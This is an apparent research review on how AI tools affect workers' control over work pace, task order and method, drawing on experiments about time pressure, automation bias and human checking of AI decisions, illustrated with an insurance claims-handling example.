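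Steptoe, Fieldman and colleagues (1993), in *Control over work pace, job strain and cardiovascular responses in middle-aged men*, avoided that problem by assigning people at random. Forty healthy men aged 55 to 65 did a visual puzzle and a mirror-drawing task in a laboratory. Half set their own pace and half worked at a pace set for them, with equal demands in both groups. During the puzzle, blood pressure rose by an average of 19.8/9.4 mmHg in the men who set their own pace and 34.1/15.5 mmHg in the others. During mirror drawing, it rose by 28.2/13.7 and 41.8/19.5 mmHg respectively. The men without control over their pace were also less accurate on the puzzle, but not at mirror drawing.

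This is the clearest evidence that having no say over speed is stressful in itself, because everyone did the same work. The kind of stress is less clear. Cortisol, another stress hormone, rose about equally in both groups. Steptoe and Pollard, writing in the occupational health encyclopaedia of the International Labour Organization (ILO), describe a proposal by Frankenhaeuser that adrenaline rises when people exert themselves and cortisol when they are distressed. If that is right, external pacing made the men's bodies work harder without making them more distressed, and the adrenaline at the sawmill was also a sign of effort. A rise in blood pressure during a short task doesn't show that anyone will develop heart disease. But the reaction was strongest among men who already had high-strain jobs, the group most likely to face external pacing every day.

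Some people prefer a machine to set the pace. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Work Pacing* (2011) cites a year-long study of industrial workers in which 45% preferred machine-paced work, 45% preferred to set their own pace, and 10% disliked work of any type. A machine's steady rhythm spares people from deciding when to push themselves, which may be welcome in a dull job. But the same article, drawing on an analysis of 85 studies, recommends self-pacing for tasks with a high mental load. Such tasks surely include deciding whether a corroded joint that failed overnight counts as a burst pipe.

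### Quotas and countdowns in software

Software can set the pace of more kinds of work than a conveyor belt could, because it can pace almost anything it can record. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), an ILO working paper, cites a survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six high-income countries, in which about 74% said their firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. That figure is an upper limit for software that sets the pace of work, because a tool that scores a salesperson's phone calls, for example, need not make anyone work faster. However, the German DiWaBe survey found that employees who received more instructions from software had less say over how fast they worked.

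Food delivery platforms give drivers a deadline for each order and track their on-time rate and average delivery time. A late delivery can lower a driver's rating and pay. Zhang, Ling and Yang (2026), in *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being*, surveyed 435 delivery drivers in three waves, measuring wellbeing by emotional exhaustion and job satisfaction. Drivers under stricter algorithmic control reported more time pressure and overload, which were linked to lower wellbeing. But they also reported better feedback and a clearer idea of what the job required, which were linked to higher wellbeing.

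The harm and the benefit may therefore come from different parts of the same app. A platform could tell drivers where to go, what the customer wants and how the last delivery went without showing a countdown. It would take an experiment to show whether that keeps the benefit and removes the harm, and this study was a survey. Like most of the literature, the study treats time pressure as a job demand. It defines time pressure as having too little time or having to work faster than usual, so a driver who chose to rush to finish early would score the same as one the app was rushing. The survey supports the claim that tight delivery times are bad for drivers, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from having no say in them.

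### Speeding up without being told to

Copilots usually don't time their users' work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months, from April to December 2025 according to the heise online news report *Study*. The company offered staff commercial AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Ye observed people at work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. The two researchers published interim results in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026.

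Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. Ye explained to Laura Counts of the university's business school that people took on work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. Because a prompt takes seconds to write, they sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which removed some of the natural pauses in the day. They also worked on several things at once, sometimes with several agents running in the background. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and new abilities, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off.

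The study covered one company in an industry that was quick to adopt AI, and it had no comparison group. The published account includes what people said about strain but no measurements of exhaustion or health. It does give a believable explanation of how people can speed up even when they still control their pace.

In the first months with a copilot, a claims handler can probably still spend twice the usual time on a claim without having to justify it. Handlers who close 30 claims a day instead of 20 do so because they can, and many enjoy it. But Ye says that expectations then reset, and what used to be extra effort becomes the standard. Once a manager is used to 30, a handler who goes back to 20 has to explain why. The handler has lost some control over their pace, even though no rule has changed and no one has imposed a timer. Handlers who never sped up may lose it too, because their colleagues'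 output sets the standard for everyone.

Habit can have a similar effect even without a manager. In the first of two experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 159 people solved logic puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with an on-screen timer in alternate blocks. People who had already worked under the timer mostly stayed fast after it disappeared, though they were free to slow down. If five minutes of timed puzzles for a few dollars can have this effect, an insurer that switches off its timer after two years shouldn't expect its handlers to slow down right away.

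A lack of orders is poor evidence that people control their own pace. What happens to those who slow down is better evidence, for example whether their ratings fall or their manager asks about it. An employer that wants people to keep this control also has to decide what to do with the time AI saves, because otherwise more work will fill it. Ye's suggestions, which the study did not test, include protecting periods of uninterrupted work, handling non-urgent AI output in batches, and pausing briefly before major decisions to hear a counterargument.

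A newer survey also suggests that workloads have grown, but it comes from Jabra, a headset maker with products to sell. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that, of more than 6,000 knowledge workers surveyed, 85% said they did more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, and only 35% said that any part of their work had shrunk. The 85% is less striking than it sounds, because between 40% and 51% reported an increase in each of five types of work, and about 96% would have reported at least one increase if those answers had been unrelated to each other. The report attributes the growth to AI, but a rise over the past year could also come from staff cuts or a busy market. The survey also asked about amounts of work, which don't show whether people chose their pace.

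### What time pressure does to checking

Researchers study how haste affects oversight by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and varying the time available. In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned 316 people to solve puzzles either with timers on the screen throughout or without them. Participants had to work out which medicine to prescribe to sick aliens, using the aliens' symptoms and a set of rules. Some participants saw an AI recommendation before they answered.

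| | Without timers | With timers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no AI | 66% | 51% |
| Correct answers, AI recommendation shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Wrong AI recommendations that people followed | 41% | 59% |
| Average time per puzzle with the AI recommendation | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |

Under time pressure, people followed well over half of the AI's wrong recommendations. Their overall accuracy hardly fell, presumably because most of the recommendations were right and made up for much of what people lost by hurrying. That is good for anyone who only wants correct answers, but it makes weaker oversight hard to notice. An insurer that tracked the share of correct decisions would see a drop of three points and could easily miss that its staff were catching far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

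Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the recommendation and adjust from it by thinking, and that they stop adjusting sooner when time is short. In their first experiment, the same people worked with and without a timer. They followed 51% of the wrong advice without the timer and 56% with it, a small and statistically unclear difference. It may have been small because hurried habits carried over into the blocks without a timer.

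Other experiments from that period had similar results. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people rely more on AI advice, use it less appropriately and become less accurate. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) covered 560 AI-assisted estimates in pathology, half of them made under time pressure. Average reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was modestly higher with time pressure (0.55) than without it (0.49). Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was almost the same in both conditions, at 3.65 and 3.63. People may rely more on AI without feeling less confident, so a manager can't count on them to complain that they have too little time to check.

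Haste also matters in real laboratories, with or without AI. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites a study of cytotechnologists, who look for abnormal cells on microscope slides. When they spent 3.7 minutes on each slide instead of 5, the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration nevertheless raised the daily limit from 100 slides to 200 for people using an automated imaging system, which leaves 2.4 minutes per slide in an eight-hour day. The system does part of the search, so the higher limit isn't necessarily reckless, but automation is clearly the reason people are allowed to work faster.

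More time doesn't guarantee better checking. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision, and varied whether and when they could use a language model. People who began on their own wrote much better essays and remembered more of the documents with 30 minutes than with 10. Those who had the model from the start gained very little from the extra time, though early access did improve the essays written in 10 minutes. People's ratings of their own thinking barely differed between the conditions.

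The task was writing, so nobody had to catch planted errors, but a claims handler needs to remember what is in the documents to notice that the AI has misread the plumber. Doubling the time allowed for each claim could therefore achieve little if the handler reads the AI's draft first and then waits for the time to run out. Similarly, in the 2024 experiment on performance pressure, people who stood to lose money for mistakes took 40% longer over their initial decisions but did not use the AI's advice any more appropriately.

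### Enough time, or a say over time

All these experiments vary how much time people have. None compares people who set their own pace with people who get the same amount of time in fixed portions, so the experiments can't show whether control over pace matters separately from the amount of time. People may need only enough time to oversee the AI, regardless of who sets it.

Old factory research gives a reason to doubt that. Hurrell and Colligan describe studies from the early 1960s in which Dudley timed experienced workers on each repetition of a task. Workers who set their own pace occasionally took much longer than usual. These long repetitions largely disappeared in paced work, and later researchers suggested that paced workers make mistakes because they have to fit the few slow items into the time available.

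Checking an AI's decisions probably follows the same pattern. Suppose nine claims in ten take two minutes to check and the tenth takes twelve, because its file contains two plumbers' reports that contradict each other. The average is three minutes. A handler who gets exactly three minutes for each claim has time left over on the nine easy ones but has to stop a quarter of the way through the tenth, which is also where the AI is most likely to be wrong. A handler who can move the spare minutes to the tenth claim can check all ten properly in the same half hour. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI, though the experiment would be cheap.

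There is some evidence that automation can overload people when it sets the pace at which they supervise it. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had people supervise a simulated network of different kinds of unmanned vehicles. An automated planner assigned tasks and routes, and prompted the operator to consider a new plan at one of three rates. Operators could accept, reject or change the plan, or request a new one at any time. Rapid replanning raised their workload so much that the whole system performed worse.

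The operators who ignored the prompts and frequently imposed new plans of their own performed worst. They had taken control of the pace and used it in a way that made more work for themselves. This suggests that more control over pace doesn't always make someone a better supervisor, although the operators chose their own strategies, and those who ignored the prompts may have been less skilled to begin with. Participants who played video games tended to cooperate with the planner more and performed better.

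In a follow-up study, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), operators could change how often the prompts appeared. Most did, and they kept their workload manageable. But the rate they started with influenced the rates they chose afterwards, and people who started with frequent prompts performed worse. A slider marked "claims per hour" would give handlers real control over pace, but they would still rush more if the insurer set the default to 38 rather than 20.

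### Sixty drafts an hour

Language-model agents worsen the problem because they can produce decisions much faster than people can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a main cause of "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex. This reflexive approval can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

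*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as a formula. V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewing time available in that period. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

Suppose an AI agent drafts 60 claim decisions an hour and a careful check takes three minutes. Each hour's drafts need 180 minutes of checking, but one handler has only 60 minutes. The handler can carefully check 20 drafts, and the other 40 have to wait, go out unchecked or get a less careful check. Carefully checking every draft would take three handlers working without pause, or four who each do 45 minutes of concentrated work an hour.

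If 5% of the drafts are wrong, that makes three wrong drafts an hour. The table uses invented catch rates of 100% for a careful check and 50% for a one-minute check, and assumes that the handler picks claims at random.

| What the insurer does | Errors caught per hour | Errors sent out per hour | Claims waiting after seven hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check of 20; the other 40 wait | 1 | 0 | 280 |
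| Careful check of 20; the other 40 go out unchecked | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One-minute check of all 60 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the drafts can't wait, hurrying through all of them is better than checking a third of them carefully, as long as the quick check catches more than a third of the errors. It plausibly could. With timers on the screen, participants in the alien experiment still rejected 41% of the wrong recommendations, down from 59%, and took only about half as long over each puzzle. So people who hurry may catch more errors per hour, though a smaller share of the errors they see. But the comparison depends heavily on the invented catch rates, and an insurer can learn the real ones only by planting errors. Hurried checking also has a drawback that the table leaves out. Each wrong refusal that a handler misses now carries the handler's approval, so nobody is likely to look at it again, and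 the handler takes the blame.

*Flow-by-Flow* gives three reasons why such a mismatch tends to last. Responsibility stays with people, their capacity grows more slowly than AI output, and anyone can submit more material, so nothing ties its volume to what reviewers can handle. The third reason applies less to an insurer, because the number of floods limits how many claims its customers file. The agent can produce sixty drafts an hour, but claims don't necessarily arrive at that rate. If customers file 120 claims a day, the agent finishes its drafts in two hours, and one handler can check them in six. That fits into a seven-hour day, as long as the drafts wait until the handler calls them up.

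Suppose instead that the software sends each letter automatically ten minutes after the agent drafts it. The handler can check 40 claims while the agent is working and three more before the last letters go out. The other 77 of the 120 decisions go out unchecked, although the agent, the claims and the handler are the same as before and the handler has nearly five hours left in the day.

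## Control over sequence

AI can change three orders in a job: the order of tasks in a day, the order of steps within a task, and the order of turns between the person and the AI. A worker can control one of these without controlling the others. Suppose the insurer switches off the timer and the checklist, but the software still opens the next claim. The handler no longer chooses between claims, but can read each file in any order and form a view before asking for a draft. If the handler picks the claims but every file opens with the AI's proposed decision at the top, they control the order of tasks but not the order of turns.

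| Set-up | Who picks the next claim | Who orders the steps | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Handler | Handler | Whichever the handler prefers |
| Timed checklist | Software | Software | Always the AI |
| Software opens claims, drafts on request | Software | Handler | Whichever the handler prefers |
| Every file opens with the AI's proposal | Handler | Handler | Always the AI |
| Software hides the proposal until the handler enters a verdict | Handler | Handler | Always the handler |

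A handler who has to enter a verdict before seeing the AI's proposal always goes first, but cannot choose the order. Most experiments on turn order concern only going first, not choosing who goes first.

### Choosing the next task

In the German DiWaBe survey, people who received more instructions from software had less say over organising their work, but a survey can't show how losing that say affects them. An experiment that simply compares people who choose their schedule with people who don't would mix the effect of choosing with the effect of the schedule, because the two groups usually end up with different schedules.

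Hockey and Earle (2006), in *Control over the scheduling of simulated office work*, used a yoked design to separate the effect of choosing a schedule from the effect of the schedule itself. Some participants decided how to schedule two hours of simulated office work. Each was matched with another participant, who had to follow the same schedule.

In the first of two experiments, people who worked harder without control were more tired. The second experiment therefore compared groups with high and low workloads. A heavy workload tired people less when they had chosen their own schedule, and it also had less effect on most measures of secondary-task performance and aftereffects. This is the buffering that Karasek predicted and that surveys often fail to find. It doesn't contradict Wheatley's finding that control over task order didn't improve job satisfaction, because a claims handler who chooses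 the order of claims could go home less tired without liking the job any better.

In the yoked design, someone who feels their attention slipping can switch to filing for a while, but their partner has to switch at the same moment, perhaps while still fresh. The benefit might therefore come more from having a schedule that fits than from choosing it. This difference would matter to an employer only if its software could tell when each handler's attention was slipping.

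Some people find this kind of freedom stressful. Parker, Jimmieson and Amiot (2013), in *Self-determination, control, and reactions to changes in workload*, gave people four rounds of an inbox exercise and raised or lowered the workload in the third. Self-determined people, who broadly act from their own interests and values, used high control to plan how to handle the change. Among people who were not self-determined, high control increased anxiety and reduced motivation, while low control protected them from stress. The study varied control over work in general, so it doesn't show that choosing the order of tasks made them anxious.

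Choosing the order also takes time. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and Staats, 2018) analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who could depart from the order of their queues. The doctors tended to group similar cases and bring forward those they expected to finish quickly, more so as they gained experience. Tasks reached the queues at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of reordering from other reasons a doctor might be slow that day.

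Reordering made the doctors less productive, especially when they picked out the shortest tasks. They worked faster when similar cases happened to arrive together, but slower when they grouped the cases themselves. Ibanez and colleagues conclude that departing from the queue took more time than the repetition saved, although experienced doctors lost less. A claims handler who spent twenty seconds choosing each of 38 claims would lose nearly 13 minutes a day, more than the timer allows for one claim.

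These results suggest a compromise, though neither study tested it. The software could sort claims into groups, such as burst pipes and storm damage, and the handler could choose when to work on each group. Handlers would keep most of the choice and avoid most of the searching. An insurer that looked only at completion times would probably remove the choice entirely, because completion times don't measure fatigue.

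### Choosing the next order in a warehouse

Order pickers fetch goods from warehouse shelves for shipping. In many warehouses, a central system assigns them orders by due date but otherwise more or less at random. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* gives the examples of a short picker who gets the top shelves and a picker afraid of heights who has to fetch boxes from high up.

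In *Is it good to have a choice?*, De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues (2025) spent three weeks letting pickers in a working warehouse choose their next order from a set that the system showed them. Eighteen permanent employees took part and worked both with and without the choice. When they could choose, their job satisfaction and motivation rose and their productivity held steady. Measures of physical wellbeing also improved, though the change was not statistically significant, and the warehouse kept the system.

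The pickers were volunteers who knew they were trying something new, and novelty alone can lift morale for three weeks. The researchers also tested the system in a laboratory with 165 students who had a background in logistics (De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues, *Involving order pickers in operational decisions*). Wellbeing again rose without a loss of productivity. Choosing from a set the system has already put together takes less searching than rearranging a whole queue, which may be why the pickers didn't slow down as the radiologists did.

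When a picker chooses one customer order, colleagues have to pick the rest. The choice therefore affects who does which work as well as when they do it, and the picker who fears heights may benefit only because someone else now climbs the ladder. The insurer would have the same problem if its handlers could leave the angriest customers to one another.

Having the machine lead doesn't always make people less satisfied. *Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers* (Pasparakis, De Vries and De Koster, 2023) reports an experiment in which people picked orders with a robot that either followed them or led the way. Job satisfaction rose in both cases, but more when people followed the robot, and following the robot also raised their self-esteem.

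### Leaving the plan to a robot

A similar preference appeared when a robot planned the work of a whole team. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), 24 people fetched and built Lego kits with a robot and a human assistant. Each participant did this three times, once assigning all the team's tasks, once assigning only their own, and once assigning none. The robot decided the sequence every time, so the experiment varied only who assigned the tasks. It is still relevant to control over sequence because it shows what happens when people let a machine plan their work.

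| Who assigned the tasks | Average time to plan | Average time to assemble |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |
| Person and robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| Person | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |

People were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned every task, although the researchers had expected them to like sharing the decision best. One participant called planning for three "a headache", while another thought there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". People who could choose their own tasks gave themselves 11–12% more work than the robot gave them. Each trial lasted about fifteen minutes, and people may feel differently about a robot that has planned their work every day for a year.

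The follow-up experiment found a drawback that the participants might not have considered. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) divided 20 people among the same three arrangements and gave everyone three minutes to study the finished schedule. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenters stopped the team and asked what each member was doing and had already done. They counted an error for each task that a participant wrongly named or left out.

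When the robot had assigned the tasks, people made an average of 7.88 errors about the team's past actions, compared with 3.38 when they had assigned the tasks themselves. They also made more errors about what everyone was doing at that moment (2.13) than people who had shared the decision with the robot (0.67). These figures are rough because each group was small, but it is plausible that people who draw up a plan know it better than people who read it for three minutes, because they have to think about each part.

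The claims handler could similarly lose the chance to notice patterns across claims. A handler who picks from the list might notice that the same plumber's name appears on six claims from one street. If the software opens the claims one at a time, with forty others in between, each of the six will probably look fine.

### The order of steps

There is less evidence on the order of steps within a task, partly because researchers tend to change the steps and their order together. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which some people judged a claim as a whole before seeing the AI's advice. Others first had to work through the AI's steps in the AI's order, checking the documents it had retrieved at each step, which was meant to make them think critically before they saw the advice. Nobody chose the order of those steps for themselves, so the experiment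 can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of breaking the task up.

A fixed order could help or harm the claims handler. If the software makes them read the plumber's whole report before the list of exclusions, they are less likely to seize on the word "corrosion". But if they follow the steps the AI took to reach its refusal, they may make the same mistake at the same point.

### Committing to a view first

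Many experiments on AI advice can't show whether people judge better when they answer before seeing the advice, because all the participants do so. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the common judge-advisor design, in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Comparing the two answers shows how much the advice changed them, but not what people would have decided if the advice had been on the screen from the start, as it is in many real products.

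Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested turn order directly, using an image-recognition system that predates today's language-model assistants. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Some saw the AI's results with the X-ray. The others had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results, and could then change it.

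The radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely changed their diagnoses and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They found the AI less useful. Surprisingly, they did not take longer to finish the task.

Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's results made people more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. When radiologists saw the results from the start, their diagnoses improved only marginally, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also followed its mistakes. The order made little difference to how much the AI swayed them on findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal.

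Whether this independence pays depends on how good the AI is. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a formal model, uses two quantities that make the trade-off easy to calculate. Let v be the chance that a handler who has the right answer keeps it when the AI is wrong, and φ the chance that they overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of claims, and let m be the share of its mistakes for which the handler has the right answer. Working independently first then beats accepting every proposal if

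0.2 × m × v > 0.8 × φ

If m is 0.5 and v is 0.8, the handler corrects eight of the AI's errors in every hundred claims. Overruling 5% of the AI's correct decisions would introduce four errors, leaving a net gain of four, but overruling 10% would introduce eight and leave no gain. If the AI were right on 95% of claims, the gain would disappear once the handler overruled about 2% of its correct decisions. An insurer that makes handlers commit first should therefore check, each time it upgrades the model, that they still improve on its decisions.

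The paper also considers a warning flag that appears before the person starts work. Working independently only on flagged cases beats doing so on every case, because it saves effort on the rest. The result assumes that the flag costs nothing, and in practice the flag has to be good at picking out the AI's mistakes. If software could do that reliably, the insurer would need the handler much less.

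### Leaving disagreements to someone else

Another remedy is to stop asking people to revise their own judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently, and another person, also not influenced by the AI, settles any disagreement. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, even with explanations, except on tasks where people did no better than chance.

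A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose each claim is either payable or not, the handler and the AI are each right on 80 of 100 claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 64 claims, both wrong on four, and disagree on the other 32. If a second handler who is also right 80% of the time decides those 32, about 26 will be decided correctly, for a total of about 90. If both handlers were only guessing, the total would be 65, and the insurer would do better to accept the AI's answer on every claim and get 80 right.

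The true gain would be smaller because real mistakes overlap, as when a badly written plumber's report misleads everyone who reads it. The insurer would also have to pay someone to read about a third of the claims again. But the procedure avoids the main weakness of committing first, because the tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend. According to *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagree with correct advice don't adopt it often enough, whereas the tiebreaker frequently sides with the AI when it is right.

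A person who starts a task may leave the AI to finish it. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) presents another formal model, in which the AI refines work that a person has started. When the person is highly skilled, the average result is better than even the best result from having the AI start and the person follow. For example, a highly skilled analyst gets more from the AI by writing a precise specification for it to extend than by asking for a broad set of options and picking from them. This supports having experts go first, but it doesn't show whether they would catch the AI's mistakes afterwards. With an agent, people can also step in midway by editing its plan before it runs.

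### Language models early or late

Experiments with language models show a clearer advantage for people who begin on their own, as long as they have enough time. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who had 30 minutes and started without the model wrote better essays than those who had the same time and could use it from the start, either throughout or for only the first ten minutes.

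The people who started with the model and then lost it are the most informative group. They had twenty minutes left to work alone, but they still wrote weaker essays and remembered less of the source documents than people who started without it. So giving handlers time alone with the file after they have read the AI's draft isn't enough. People who started alone kept their advantage when they got the model for only the last ten minutes.

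Studies of other tasks suggest the same. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared introducing a model before and after people had come up with their own ideas. Zhi and colleagues report that ideas were less original when people used a model throughout than when they used it only in the second half. They also cite a maths teaching experiment in which a model's explanations helped most when students had already attempted the problems. These tasks tested thinking and remembering, which are only part of oversight.

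Some people start work on their own before turning to AI, even when nothing requires them to. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), six of the eight participants with unlimited access to a language model started their essays themselves and used the model later. Eight people are too few to generalise from, and essay writers may care more about using their own ideas than a claims handler does on the thirtieth claim of the day.

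### Assistants that interrupt

An assistant that interrupts changes the turn order even for people who choose their own tasks and steps. Suppose the handler is reading the first page of the plumber's report when a "likely slow leak" banner appears. The handler didn't ask for a draft, but will now read the second page with the AI's interpretation in mind.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) compares AI help that an advisor requests with help that arrives unasked. In both versions of the experiment, a student picks an invalid course and the advisor misses the mistake. Either the advisor then asks the AI for help and it finds the error, or the AI flags the error automatically. Both corrections come before the final schedule, so the versions differ in who starts the AI's turn. Participants then rated the advisor and the AI. These ratings measure how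 an advisor looks after a correction, not whether interruptions tire advisors or make them less accurate.

Prompts and corrections may add to people's workload. Frequent prompts overloaded the operators in the unmanned-vehicle experiment by Cummings and colleagues. Fogliato and colleagues liken reopening a finished judgement to recovering from an interruption, which suggests that even a well-timed correction takes effort. The insurer could hold the banner back until the handler has entered a verdict, and show it only if the two differ. The handler would then get fewer interruptions, and none before forming a view.

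### Is task order about fatigue and turn order about oversight?

The best evidence links task order mainly to fatigue and turn order mainly to oversight, but partly because of what researchers chose to measure. Hockey and Earle did not test whether people caught an AI's errors, and Fogliato and colleagues did not report how tired the radiologists were.

The division also looks too sharp. People who left the planning to a robot knew less about what their team was doing, which is an oversight problem, though in that experiment they gave up the choice of who did what, not the order of tasks. Tired people probably also check less carefully, so letting them choose the order of their tasks could improve oversight by the end of a shift. And writing a verdict on all 38 claims before seeing the AI's may well be tiring, even though the radiologists who gave their own judgment first took no longer.

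A better-supported difference is whether people had a choice. In the yoked experiment, both people in a pair had the same schedule, so the benefit came from having chosen it. In the experiments on turn order, the researchers decided who went first, so any benefit came from the order itself. Letting people choose the order might even undo that benefit. The radiologists found the AI more useful when its results were there from the start, and a handler with a long queue would probably open the draft first too.

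The insurer may therefore have to let handlers choose the order of their claims but hide the AI's proposal until they have entered a verdict. It could test this by combining the yoked design with planted errors. Some handlers would choose the order of their claims, and matched colleagues would follow the same order. Both would see the AI's proposal before entering a verdict on half the claims and afterwards on the other half. The insurer would count the errors they caught and ask how tired they were at the end of each shift, to learn whether choosing the task order affects oversight as well as fatigue. To learn whether turn order affects fatigue, it would have to alternate turn order by the day instead of by the claim.

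## Control over method

Control over method is separate from skill, and a worker can have either without the other. A claims handler who joined last month may be free to telephone the plumber about any file but not know what to ask. A handler with twenty years' experience knows that a crust of limescale around a joint points to a slow leak, but can't act on that if the software accepts only its own six steps.

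Training would help the new handler but not the experienced one, who would benefit from having the checklist unlocked. The new handler might well do worse without the locked checklist. Questionnaires can fail to separate these two problems. Karasek's measure of skill discretion covers both using and developing skills, so a low score could come from either problem.

Control and skill also affect each other over time. People lose skills they aren't allowed to use, and an employer can then cite that loss as a reason to keep the checklist. A handler who has a copilot and full freedom over how to work may lose skill too. If they let the copilot draft every decision for two years, they may no longer be able to decide a difficult claim without it.

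With AI, choosing a method also includes deciding how much of the work to give it. Airlines have had to decide who makes a similar choice about cockpit automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that began with rigid, ranked levels of automation. After some experience, the airlines gave pilots more control over method by letting them use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

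### From practice to oversight

A common argument is that people can't oversee an AI unless they keep control over method. People notice errors in work they understand, and they understand work they practise. If AI takes over the method, they stop practising and will gradually stop noticing the AI's errors.

Writing about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described designers who think operators are unreliable and want to eliminate them from the system, but still leave them some tasks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises her argument that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced, and that people need skill to monitor automation.

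The first premise is true only of some errors. A handler has to know how the policy treats corroded joints to see that the AI has misread the plumber's report, but anyone can spot a payment of £41,000 against an invoice for £4,100. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, note that the tasks most open to AI often have outputs that people can check against clear rules, tests or known answers. People can oversee such outputs without following the method. But a handler has no known answer to check against when judging whether a leak was slow or sudden, and a customer who is wrongly refused may give up, so the insurer never learns of the mistake.

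The second premise is too strong, because understanding can outlast practice, perhaps by decades. A piano teacher who stopped playing years ago because of arthritis can still hear wrong notes. But this doesn't help a handler who never had the practice.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the AI takes over. If a copilot summarises the file, the handler still decides, so they keep practising decisions but get worse at reading plumbers' reports. If the copilot drafts the decision, the handler may stop practising both.

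Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that overseers need practice, not that they need control over method. The insurer could order its handlers to decide every tenth claim without the AI, following a set procedure. That would give them plenty of practice without any control over method. Handlers who were free to choose might use the copilot every time and get no practice. The case for control over method is stronger if choosing their own approach teaches people something that following a set procedure doesn't.

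### Out of the loop

When people leave a task to a machine, they often do it poorly if the machine fails and they have to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Their usual explanations are that people lose situation awareness (knowledge of what is currently happening), trust the machine too much, and lose skills through lack of practice. Most experiments are too short for skills to fade, so they mainly test the first two explanations.

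Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a simulated control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people shared these functions with a computer in different ways, and the computer failed several times. Having the computer carry out the selected option helped performance most while the computer worked, but people who had not been doing this themselves recovered worse when it failed.

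Two other results fit the argument about practice less well. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation, perhaps because they had attention to spare. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two other researchers combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function, or took over later functions such as choosing and acting. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned, but did worse when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

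The table gives the average rank correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. A positive figure means the measure tended to improve as automation increased.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The researchers ranked the conditions and left out the size of the differences, so the correlations show how consistent the pattern was but not how much worse people became.

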